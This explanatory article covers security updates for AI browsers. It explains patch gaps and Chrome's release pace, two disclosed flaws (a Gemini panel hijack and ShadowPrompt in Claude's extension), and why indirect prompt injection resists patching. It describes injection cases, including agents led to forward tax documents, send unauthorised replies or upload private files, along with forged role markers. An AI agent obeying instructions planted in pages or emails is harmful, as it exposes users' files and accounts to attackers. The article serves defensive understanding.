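# Security updates for AI browsers and the models behind them: what patches can and cannot fix

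## What are the parts of an AI browser, and what does it mean to patch one?

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, in which a language model reads pages and can act for the user. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. The user can type a request, say for the cheapest morning train to Leeds, and the software opens the pages, compares the fares and fills in the booking form. In an ordinary browser, the user would do these steps themselves. The model together with the code that lets it click, type, navigate and read in the browser is called the agent.

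Like any browser, an AI browser has flaws that attackers can use, and its maker has to keep fixing them. Some of the product is code on the user's computer, which the company fixes by releasing a new version. The model and much of what surrounds it run on the company's servers, where the company can change them through server-side updates that don't require the user to install anything.

### Products in use in December 2026

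Perplexity, a search company, makes Comet, a complete browser that people install alongside or in place of their existing one. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source browser code that also powers Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, a 30 November news report on a lawsuit against Perplexity.

Google builds its assistant, Gemini, into Chrome. Anyone with Gemini in Chrome can ask it to summarize a page, but only paying subscribers can use auto browse, the feature that acts on pages. Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* put the limits at 20 multi-step requests a day on the AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Google had also opened auto browse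 to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India.

In May 2026 Microsoft retired the separate "Copilot Mode" for its assistant, Copilot, and moved the mode's features into Edge itself. The agent is now called Browse with Copilot, and the only consumers who can use it are Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, on desktop computers, according to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026). The agent in Edge for Business, the edition for companies, was in limited preview in May, under policies that a firm's administrators set, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026). It has been generally available since November under the name Copilot Cowork, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026).

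Anthropic and OpenAI instead add an agent to a browser the user already has. Claude in Chrome is an extension for Anthropic's paying customers. Its side panel is still in beta for direct use, and Anthropic is also introducing a browser inside its Claude desktop app (Anthropic, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*). OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome can work on sites where the user is already signed in (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser*). The ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows also has a built-in browser, which keeps its cookies and logins separate from the user's Chrome profile (OpenAI, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*). OpenAI's earlier stand-alone browser, ChatGPT Atlas, is out of service, but much of what the company has published about securing agents concerns it.

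### The layers

All these products have roughly the same six layers. The bottom layer is the browser engine, which fetches a page, runs its scripts and draws it on the screen. An extension has no engine of its own, so a user of Claude in Chrome depends on Google for that layer and on Anthropic for most of the others. In one arrangement, ChatGPT's cloud browser, the engine runs on a remote computer instead of the user's machine, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains.

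Above the engine is the code that gives the model its tools. The model can make requests only in text, such as to click at a certain point on the screen. Ordinary program code carries out each request, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which then produces its next request. The permissions that Claude in Chrome needs at installation show roughly what such code can do. One lets it read the text of pages. Another, which Chrome calls "debugger", lets it press buttons, type and take screenshots. Others let it open and close tabs, download files and learn the screen size so that clicks land in the right place. Websites can supply tools too. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app automatically discovers tools that a supported page offers to agents under a proposed standard named WebMCP, and users can switch this off.

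The model runs in the company's data centres. Some products let the user choose among several models (Claude in Chrome works with all of Anthropic's public models), but the company decides which checkpoint, or saved version of the trained parameters, each model name refers to, and it can replace that checkpoint with another.

Each time the model runs, it receives text called its context, which includes the user's request, the contents of the page and a record of what the agent has done so far. The company also adds standing instructions, which the user does not normally see. These describe the tools and set rules, including safety rules. Rewording them is the easiest way for a company to change an agent's behaviour, since it requires no new code or training.

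Guard models are separate models or classifiers that check page content or proposed actions for signs of attack. Anthropic uses such safety classifiers for Claude in Chrome, but warns that the extension "is still risky".

The last part is stored memories and settings. With the user's permission, Copilot in Edge can draw on browsing history, and it can refer back to past chats. ChatGPT's desktop app keeps a list of websites the user has allowed or blocked, and asks before using a new one unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. These records can remain after the program is removed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells former users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes the memories it gathered.

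The table shows the usual arrangement. Individual products depart from it in places, and companies do not always disclose where a given check runs.

| Layer | Who maintains it | How a change reaches the user | Does a version number show? | Can the user delay or refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | The Chromium project, then the company that ships the browser | A new browser version, which takes effect after a restart | Yes, in the browser's "About" page | Delay, by not restarting; administrators can hold a version back |
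| Tool code | The browser maker, or the AI company behind the extension or app | A new version of the browser, extension or app, usually automatic | Yes, though users of extensions seldom see it | Rarely, short of switching the feature off or removing it |
| Remote model | The AI company | Server-side update | At most the model's name | No, though some products offer a choice of models |
| Standing instructions | The AI company | Usually a server-side update | No | No |
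| Guard models | The AI company | Usually a server-side update | No | No |
| Memories and settings | The user, within the options that the company provides | The user edits them; memories also build up with use | No | Largely: the user can change settings and delete many memories |

A version number therefore covers less of an AI browser than of an ordinary one. *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) describes version 26.40 of Comet for the iPhone, which Perplexity released in October. The number identified the app's code, but not the model, standing instructions or guard models in use that day.

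Even the tool code can change without the user's involvement. According to the complaint in the lawsuit, as summarised in Infobae's *Demandan a Perplexity* (2026), Perplexity automatically installs and updates at least three extensions in Comet. The plaintiffs' main allegation concerns the settings layer. They say that after they switched off "Allow Comet to access your browser history", these extensions kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited. No court has ruled on this, and Perplexity did not immediately respond to requests for comment, CNA reported. Whatever the outcome, the setting works only if the code carries it out, and Perplexity can replace that code whenever it chooses.

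Users can sometimes go back to an earlier version after a change. Anthropic is moving the Claude side panel to a new design but still lets people return to the old one. A change to Microsoft's Copilot was more disruptive and could leave users without the assistant in Edge's sidebar for days, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pushed Copilot hard in Edge, now some users can't access it*.

### An ordinary security patch

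A security patch is a change to program code that removes a specific flaw and reaches users as a new version. In Atlas, the prompt that asks users to approve an extension's permissions failed to appear in some cases. OpenAI listed the fix in its *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* alongside fixes for a flickering tab bar and misaligned side tabs, without describing it as a security problem. But a bug like this would be a security flaw if it let an extension proceed as though the user had agreed.

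The repair would usually begin with a private report from an outside researcher or one of the company's testers, who describes the flaw and supplies something that triggers it. Engineers reproduce the problem on a current version, judge how much damage it could do and look for the faulty code. The fix may be small, perhaps a single added check that makes the program wait until the user has answered the prompt.

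Then they run the trigger again to confirm that it no longer works, and run the program's existing tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Good practice is to keep the trigger as a permanent test, which will catch the flaw if a later change reintroduces it. The company releases the corrected program under a new version number, often to a small share of users first. On most computers the browser downloads the update in the background but keeps running the old, flawed code until the next restart.

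Security engineers distinguish between an instance, which is one working attack, and a class, which is every attack that exploits the same weakness. If ten people each write a different extension that exploits the missing prompt, those are ten instances of one class, which also includes every other extension that could exploit it. The patch stops the whole class, even if the engineers have seen only one of the ten, because every attack in the class needs the program to skip the check and the program no longer skips it.

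### Indirect prompt injection

An agent can be attacked even if its code has no faults. Suppose a user asks for a summary of six unread emails. One is a newsletter from a garden centre that contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to put the newsletter at the top of the summary. The tool code opens the mailbox and passes the text of all six emails to the model, along with the user's request and the company's standing instructions. The model should treat the newsletter's instruction as part of the material to summarise. If it follows the instruction instead, the summary starts with the newsletter, and a message from the user's landlord appears further down.

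This is indirect prompt injection: the agent follows instructions placed in a page, email or file as if the user had given them. It is indirect because the instructions come from material the agent reads, not from someone typing to the model. The garden centre example does no great harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which the user again asks for a summary of unread mail and the agent forwards tax documents to a stranger. It also lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page as places where an agent can encounter such instructions.

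The engine displayed the mailbox correctly, and the tool code carried out valid requests in an account the user is signed in to. Unlike in the Atlas example, there is no missing check, so it is less obvious where a repair should go. The company can train the model further, reword the standing instructions, adjust a guard model, or change the tool code so the agent must ask before it sends anything. Google uses at least two of these methods for auto browse. A Chrome product director told Hindustan Times that the company trains its models to detect known threats such as prompt injection, and that auto browse asks for confirmation before some sensitive tasks.

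Companies describe such work in the same terms as ordinary patching. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a "security update" to the agent in Atlas, which included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI wrote of discovering and patching exploits. Much of that update does not meet the definition of a security patch given above, because training changes how a model tends to respond and does not remove an identifiable faulty line of code.

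The word "class" also has broader and narrower senses. The garden centre's newsletter is one instance of indirect prompt injection. Rephrasing its sentence, translating it into Polish or moving it to a calendar invitation produces another instance of the same class, because each version depends on the agent following instructions that did not come from the user. OpenAI used the term more narrowly when it said that a new class of attacks had prompted its update. It meant a group of attacks that its internal testing had recently found, and an agent can learn to ignore that group while remaining vulnerable to others.

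## Why does an AI browser still need ordinary security updates?

An attacker who finds a flaw in a browser's engine or tool code can exploit it without influencing the model. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's security team found in Chrome early that year. An attacker who had already taken over the process that draws web pages could have used it to make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, since long before Chrome had an assistant, and retraining Gemini would not have fixed it.

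AI browsers inherit flaws like this from the engine. Their makers also add new code, such as side panels and channels that let web pages send messages to the assistant, and programmers make ordinary mistakes there too.

### The patch gap

Chromium's code is public, so when an engineer fixes a flaw in the main codebase, anyone can read the changed lines before most people have a browser that contains them. According to *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release note for Chrome 153, Google may keep the bug report closed until a majority of users have the fix, but the code alone can reveal the flaw. If a change makes the browser check that a block of memory is still in use, a skilled reader can infer that older versions skip the check, and can then try to build a web page that exploits the flaw. Engineers call this an N-day attack because it comes some number of days after the fix,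 while a zero-day attack comes before any fix exists.

Fixes in the main codebase typically take weeks to reach the stable version of Chrome, which nearly all its users run, although engineers copy the more severe ones directly into the current stable version. The makers of Comet, Edge and other Chromium browsers then have to merge the corrected code into their own, test it and release an update, and users have to restart the browser to apply it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes public in the shared code and when it reaches users of a product built on that code.

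People who use Gemini in Chrome or Claude's Chrome extension get their browser engine directly from Google, while Comet users have to wait for a second company to deliver engine updates. According to heise online's *Chrome*, a German news report on three critical flaws, Chrome's flaws regularly turn up in Edge and Brave too, and the makers of those browsers were expected to release updates shortly.

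The second company's delay is harder to establish, and there appear to be no published measurements of it for Comet, or for Atlas while it existed. Chromium Drift, a public dashboard, compares the Chromium versions in major browsers with the one in Chrome, and marks a browser in red if it is two or more major versions behind. This comparison is a rough guide to safety, as its maker acknowledges, because some companies deliberately stay on an older version and copy the newer security fixes into it. Others use their own numbering, which makes it hard to tell which Chromium version they have.

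The closest thing to a measurement in an AI product comes from a forum post, *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?* Cursor is an AI coding tool with a built-in browser. A user found that this browser ran Chromium 142 when Chrome had reached 144, which put it about eight weeks behind on the release schedule at the time. This is one observation on one computer, and it doesn't show whether Cursor had copied any later fixes into the older version.

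The last delay comes from users, who can fall behind on updates if they never close the browser. Malwarebytes' *Update Chrome now to protect against an actively exploited vulnerability* (2026) warned of this when Chrome 153 came out. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws that version fixed. Google is working on replacing parts of Chrome while it runs, so most updates would no longer need a full restart. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has restarted by itself when an update is waiting and the user has closed every window.

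### Chrome's release schedule in late 2026

Google has released a new major version of Chrome every two weeks since Chrome 153 came out on 8 September 2026, up from every four weeks since 2021. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives the growing number of security fixes as one reason for the change. Google has also issued weekly security updates between major versions since 2023, and in July 2026 it said it was piloting two a week.

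Chrome's two-week release cycle can shorten the patch gap, based on the dates in Mason and Ravichandran's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026). Google prepares each major version from a copy of the main codebase taken on a fixed day, so a fix that misses the copy has to wait for the next version. Under the old schedule, a fix that just missed the 24 August copy for Chrome 153 would have waited 57 days for Chrome 154 on 20 October. Under the new one, Google took the copy for Chrome 153 on 17 August and set the release of Chrome 154 for 22 September, which cuts the longest wait to 36 days. Fixes that engineers copy into the current stable version arrive sooner.

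Google was still following the schedule in November. Its *Chrome Releases* (2026) lists a stable desktop update on Tuesday 3 November, exactly eight weeks after Chrome 153. Mason and Ravichandran say Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also adopting faster cycles, but they do not name Perplexity.

Companies that build Chromium into their own products can instead follow Extended Stable, a slower version with a new major release every eight weeks and security fixes in between. Google now recommends the two-week version as more secure, and its October log shows that fixes can reach that version sooner. A stable update that month fixed CVE-2026-110151, a critical flaw in Chrome's media code. (A CVE is a public identification number for a specific software vulnerability.) The fix was not listed in the accompanying Extended Stable update and arrived one update later, even though Google maintains both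 versions.

### More flaws found, more fixes to install

The number of fixes rose sharply during 2026. The table gives the count in the release note that introduced each major version. The earlier counts come from copies of the notes kept by Mondoo (2026), a security company, and the later counts come directly from Google (2026).

| Chrome version | Stable release in 2026 | Security fixes | Source |
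|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 10 March | 29 | Mondoo |
| 148 | 5 May | 127 | Mondoo |
| 149 | 2 June | 429 | Mondoo |
| 151 | July | 370 | Google |
| 152 | August | 327 | Google |
| 153 | 8 September | 230 | Google |

Chrome 153 came out about two weeks after its predecessor instead of four, so its lower figure does not indicate a decline. The table also leaves out smaller updates between major versions. Google counts 1,072 security fixes across Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. By the end of July, the total for the year had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

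In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was seeing more security bugs, mainly because AI models had become good at finding them. Google's own bug-finding system gives Gemini and other models access to Chrome's source code, its change history and a record of its past vulnerabilities. A separate "critic" agent reviews the findings, using developers' notes on which parts of the code may trust which others. Google runs the search over the same code repeatedly because a model can miss a flaw on one pass and find it on the next. Other agents then draft several possible fixes and write tests, and a human developer reviews the result.

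Google's staff and systems reported nine of the ten critical flaws fixed in Chrome 152. Outsiders are also using AI to find flaws. Google credited 15 of the 37 fixes in one October update to Xinyang Ge, and one of those entries identifies Ge as working at Anthropic and "assisted by Claude". Firefox, which does not use Chromium, has had a similar surge in fixes. *Browser Security in the Age of Mythos* (Litty, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 22 Firefox flaws in February and 271 at the end of April, all found by Anthropic's models.

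The flaws existed before anyone counted them, and each fix removes one, so the rise does not mean that Chrome became less safe in 2026. It does make a long patch gap more dangerous. Litty, head of security at the browser-protection company Menlo Security, points out that turning a known flaw into a dependable attack used to take time and rare skills, and that the models now help with this too. A browser maker one major version behind left up to 29 publicly corrected flaws open in March and up to 429 in June. Not all of these would have affected every Chromium browser, and many were hard to exploit, but the work of keeping up had grown more than tenfold.

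Google has so far kept pace with the reports. Its *Stronger with every update* says that assessing, fixing, testing and releasing a correction takes one to two days. Outside measurements are much longer, so Google's figure may apply only to urgent cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that Chrome took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026, compared with 50 days from 2020 to 2023. When the report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the median was 16 to 26 days. In a broader sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, the median for fixed flaws was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

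Most of these fixes each correct one mistake in one place in the code. In the October update, 25 of the 37 were for "use after free" errors, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker control what the program finds there. Google is also trying to prevent this kind of error throughout the code. It has added protections that make leftover references to memory harmless, and it is rewriting some components in Rust, a programming language that prevents most such mistakes. But the vast majority of Chromium is still written in C++, an older language, so individual fixes will be necessary for years.

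### CVE-2026-0628: a panel with more power than a tab

Two flaws from the winter of 2025–26 were in code that existed only because of an AI feature. The companies that found them have a commercial interest in extension security. Palo Alto Networks, whose research group is Unit 42, sells a browser that it says prevents attacks by extensions, and Koi Security sells tools for monitoring extensions.

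Unit 42 examined Chrome's Gemini panel. The panel displays the same web application that opens in an ordinary tab, but in the panel Chrome also lets the application take screenshots, read local files and use the camera and microphone, so that the assistant can carry out complex tasks.

Some browser extensions have permission to intercept and alter web traffic, which is how ad blockers work. Chrome deliberately lets such an extension alter Gemini's page in a tab, where the page has no special powers. Unit 42 found that the extension could also alter the page inside the panel. Any script it inserted there ran with the panel's powers, which the extension did not otherwise have.

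In a demonstration for Google, the researchers used an ordinary extension to turn on the camera and microphone without consent, access files and folders, and take screenshots of any website with an encrypted connection. They could also make the panel show a fake page, which a user might well trust because the panel is part of the browser. The victim only had to install the extension and click the Gemini button, and the attack did not depend on how the model interpreted any text.

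Google released the fix on 6 January 2026 in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026). In the GCVE vulnerability record (2026), Google describes the cause as "insufficient policy enforcement in WebView tag". The WebView tag embeds a web page inside another part of the browser. The wording implies that Chrome restricted what extensions could do to privileged pages but did not fully enforce the restriction on embedded ones, and that the fix enforces it there.

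A repair of this kind can be complete because Chrome can always identify which component has loaded a page. It can block every change an extension tries to make to the page in the panel without judging whether the script looks harmful, so an attacker can't get around the fix by rewriting the script. The fix closes only this route, and a different programming mistake could open another one into the same panel.

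Unit 42 says it reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, which would mean the repair took 75 days. TechRepublic says the flaw was reported on 23 November, which would make it 44 days. The details were public by 3 March, eight weeks after the fix, when Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) summarised them. By then most Chrome users had probably restarted at least once.

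### ShadowPrompt: trusting every claude.ai subdomain

The second flaw was in the tool code of Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. Web pages can send messages to the extension, and one type of message, which Anthropic had created for an introductory demonstration, could contain a prompt for Claude to carry out. To keep other websites from sending these messages, the extension checked the sender's domain, but it accepted any domain ending in .claude.ai.

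Anthropic did not write all the code at those addresses. One subdomain hosted software from Arkose Labs, which makes the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. An outdated version of a puzzle component was still online there, with a flaw that let another website run script inside it. According to Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt*, an attacker's page could load this component invisibly and use it to send Claude a prompt. Because the prompt came from a trusted address, the extension passed it on as though the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the page for the attacker to be able to have Claude read their files in Google Drive or send emails in their name.

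More training would have done little to stop ShadowPrompt. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the text of pages and emails, but ShadowPrompt put the attacker's words where the user's own request normally appears.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts these messages only from claude.ai itself, over an encrypted connection. Three days later Koi ran its demonstration again, and the extension rejected the message as coming from an untrusted origin. Koi advised users to make sure they had version 1.0.41 or later.

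The new check compares the sender's address with a single permitted one and rejects any other, regardless of how the prompt is worded. This blocks attacks from all other subdomains, including any that Anthropic creates later. The extension still trusts claude.ai, so a script flaw on the main site could have the same effect, but Anthropic now has to defend one address instead of an open-ended set.

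Anthropic closed Koi's report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the faulty puzzle component still exposed people who had not updated the extension. Koi notified Arkose Labs, which blocked access to the component on 19 February. This second fix was made on a server, so people with the old version were protected without updating. The public learned of ShadowPrompt in March, when The Hacker News (2026) reported Koi's findings.

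### The end of ChatGPT Atlas

Both repairs depended on a company that was still maintaining its product. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would discontinue ChatGPT Atlas and shut the browser down on 9 August, giving users about 30 days to save their bookmarks and other data. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI urged users to move before the deadline because browsers need continuous security maintenance and a discontinued one "may degrade or stop receiving security updates". Since the shutdown, OpenAI has stated that Atlas receives no more updates.

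Atlas used Chromium, and Chromium's engineers have continued to publish fixes. Chrome 152 and 153, the first two major versions after Atlas shut down, contained 557 fixes in total. If someone managed to keep a copy of Atlas running, it would never receive the fixes that applied to its engine. Its patch gap would be permanent, and attackers would have unlimited time to study the corrected code.

The same is true of any abandoned browser, but an ordinary one usually keeps working as it becomes less safe. The maker of an AI browser can also withdraw the model. The agent then stops acting in the user's accounts, leaving an outdated browser that may still hold passwords and login cookies. It would be worse if a company stopped patching the browser but left the model available, because the agent would keep opening pages, some of them chosen by the model, in an engine with publicly known flaws.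 OpenAI avoided this by setting one date for the whole product.

Users of an extension depend on two companies, which gives them some protection if one withdraws. If Anthropic abandoned Claude in Chrome, Google would still patch the engine, and users could remove the extension and keep using Chrome. Atlas users had to replace the browser and the agent together. Another company could in principle have taken over maintaining the open-source Chromium part, but only OpenAI could supply the model.

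Moving to another browser also carried risks. Exporting saved passwords from Atlas created a file with the passwords in readable form, which OpenAI tells former users to delete after importing it elsewhere. It also warns them not to share exported cookie files, which can let someone else into accounts where the user is signed in. Users who missed the deadline can ask OpenAI's support staff for help, but OpenAI does not guarantee that any data can be recovered.

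## Why can a patch not remove prompt injection as it removes a coding error?

Anthropic's fix for ShadowPrompt checks the sender's address, so it works however an attacker words the prompt. Engineers have no such check for prompt injection through an ordinary web page. The model has to receive the page for the agent to do its job, and whether an injection succeeds depends on how the model responds to the words.

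### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. Before each step, the agent's code joins everything in the model's context, including the standing instructions and the web page, into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one. This repeats until there is a complete answer or a request to click something.

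The code usually adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the page begins, but the markers are tokens too, and they go through the same calculation as everything else. When the garden centre's newsletter contains a request for the top place in the summary, that request and the user's are both inputs to the calculation. Training makes the model much more likely to act on the user's request, but no rule in the program prevents it from acting on the newsletter's.

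The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it after noticing that many security specialists took prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable fix.

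### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by customer name, and the programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for a customer called Smith. For a customer called O'Brien, the database receives:

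```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database reads the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command, which here causes only an error message. But if an attacker types working SQL after the apostrophe, the database may reveal or change other people's records. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, traces the flaw to joining commands and user input in this way.

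Programmers can search the input for dangerous characters and neutralise them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned in March 2024 that such filtering is brittle and that attackers frequently get past it, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*. The two agencies recommended parameterised queries instead. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives an example in which a question mark stands in for the name:

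```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database works out from this text alone that the command is one lookup with a gap for one value. The program supplies the name separately. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, keeping values out of the command string removes the need to neutralise special characters. The database now treats the apostrophe in O'Brien, and anything an attacker types after it, as part of a name. This protection covers inputs that nobody has tested, because no input can change the command's structure once the database has determined it.

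Some parts of a query cannot be parameterised, as GitHub notes, and programmers have to remember to parameterise the rest. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* criticises manufacturers for still shipping products with SQL injection flaws two decades after the problem became widely known. Even so, such flaws are now rare on websites, according to David C, who puts their peak at around 2010.

### Why labelling the page is weaker

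The equivalent fix for an AI browser would be to label page text as untrusted. The browser company Brave suggested this in August 2025, after finding that instructions in a web page could take control of Comet. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, replied in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025) that this was not so easy, because nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model tell trusted instructions from untrusted content in the same stream of tokens.

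A parameterised query keeps the customer's name away from the part of the database that interprets commands, but a language model reads the page along with the label, which is only one more input that may affect what it does. Attackers can also forge labels because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out, role markers are themselves tokens and can be imitated. The browser's code can strip exact copies of the markers from a page, but the model may still give the genuine ones too little weight.

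Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on role markers, which label text by its source. They placed identical passages of web text inside different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real chatbot conversations and labelled them as tool output, the category that includes web pages. Across four models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user. The models were identifying the source of the text largely by how it sounded.

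This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user, and 70% in the group where the resemblance was strongest. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Labels still help. David C recommends them to make attacks harder, and researchers are trying to increase their effect on models. *LTBD* (2026) describes a method that trains four special markers for the start and end of trusted and untrusted text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings "do not create a hard security boundary".

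### Why passing a test does not certify a fix

An engineer who fixed the missing permission prompt in Atlas could read the corrected code and see why every extension must now wait for the user's answer. Retraining a model changes billions of numbers that an engineer can't read this way, so the company has to rely much more on tests.

An attacker can vary the same instruction endlessly by translating it, spelling it oddly or adding meaningless text, while training and testing can cover only a finite number of variants. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalise this problem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a secure agent as one whose decisions about refusing requests or using tools depend on what a page means, and never on how its author encoded that meaning. Unless the model's design forces it to handle all variants alike, correct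 behaviour on the tested ones does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

They also set a limit on how well any method can tell trusted from untrusted text by examining the model's internal representation of it. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

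The proof by Pant and colleagues supports the claim that training and testing alone cannot guarantee perfect prevention in models of this kind. It does not support their broader conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible, because the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a successful attack exists against every model. They also assume, rather than prove, that the two kinds of text overlap deep inside the model. In their small trial, two models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. Even so, the argument explains why a company cannot treat a long list of defeated attacks as proof that it has stopped the whole class of attacks.

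Repeating a test can also give different results, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose an attack works once in every 100 attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and that result would apply to only one wording of the attack on one version of the model. Removing the randomness makes the tests repeatable but not conclusive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, notes that an attacker can still find a change to the input that produces a forbidden action.

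Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared the open model Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained further to resist prompt injection. In one test the user had asked only for a summary, but an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama sent an unauthorised reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%.

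In another test, the models had to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections by sending an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. A company that checked only for obedience would have given both models a perfect score and missed the drop in warnings. Ordinary patches have side effects too, but engineers can trace which parts of a program use the code they changed.

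### When the agent should act on what it reads

A bank's database never needs to treat a customer's name as a command, but an agent often needs to follow instructions on a page. For example, someone who asks it to renew a parking permit wants it to follow the council's instructions for filling in the form.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data should not be the main goal. They describe an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the right response depends on whether the statement is true. An agent that ignored the email would be safe from a false claim, but it would also ignore a genuine approval.

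They support this with a proof about two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the evidence that it is. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

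The agent can avoid the trade-off by getting better evidence, for example by asking the user or checking a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, though the proof does not show that such pairs will always exist.

Guard models face the same difficulty. The two researchers gave Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers 8,400 emails in pairs that differed by a single clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority the user had not granted. The classifiers did about as well as guessing, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59, where chance is 0.5. The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the emails, not what the user had authorised.

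### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He advises limiting both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and distrusting claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

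Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. It was more optimistic about living with the problem, and hoped that continually searching for new attacks and training its models against them would make successful attacks rarer and more expensive to carry out. It wants users to eventually trust an agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague.

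Willison doubts that this is enough for a browser. In August 2025 he wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), he argues that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. But he welcomed OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across all its users, which could give a successful one little time to spread. He also praised the option to let the agent browse without access to the user's accounts.

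OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is a fair argument for tolerating some risk. People can always be defrauded, yet companies let their staff read email and pay invoices. The companies set payment limits, require a second signature for large sums and watch for unusual transfers. With similar safeguards, an agent could be worth using even if attacks on it sometimes succeeded.

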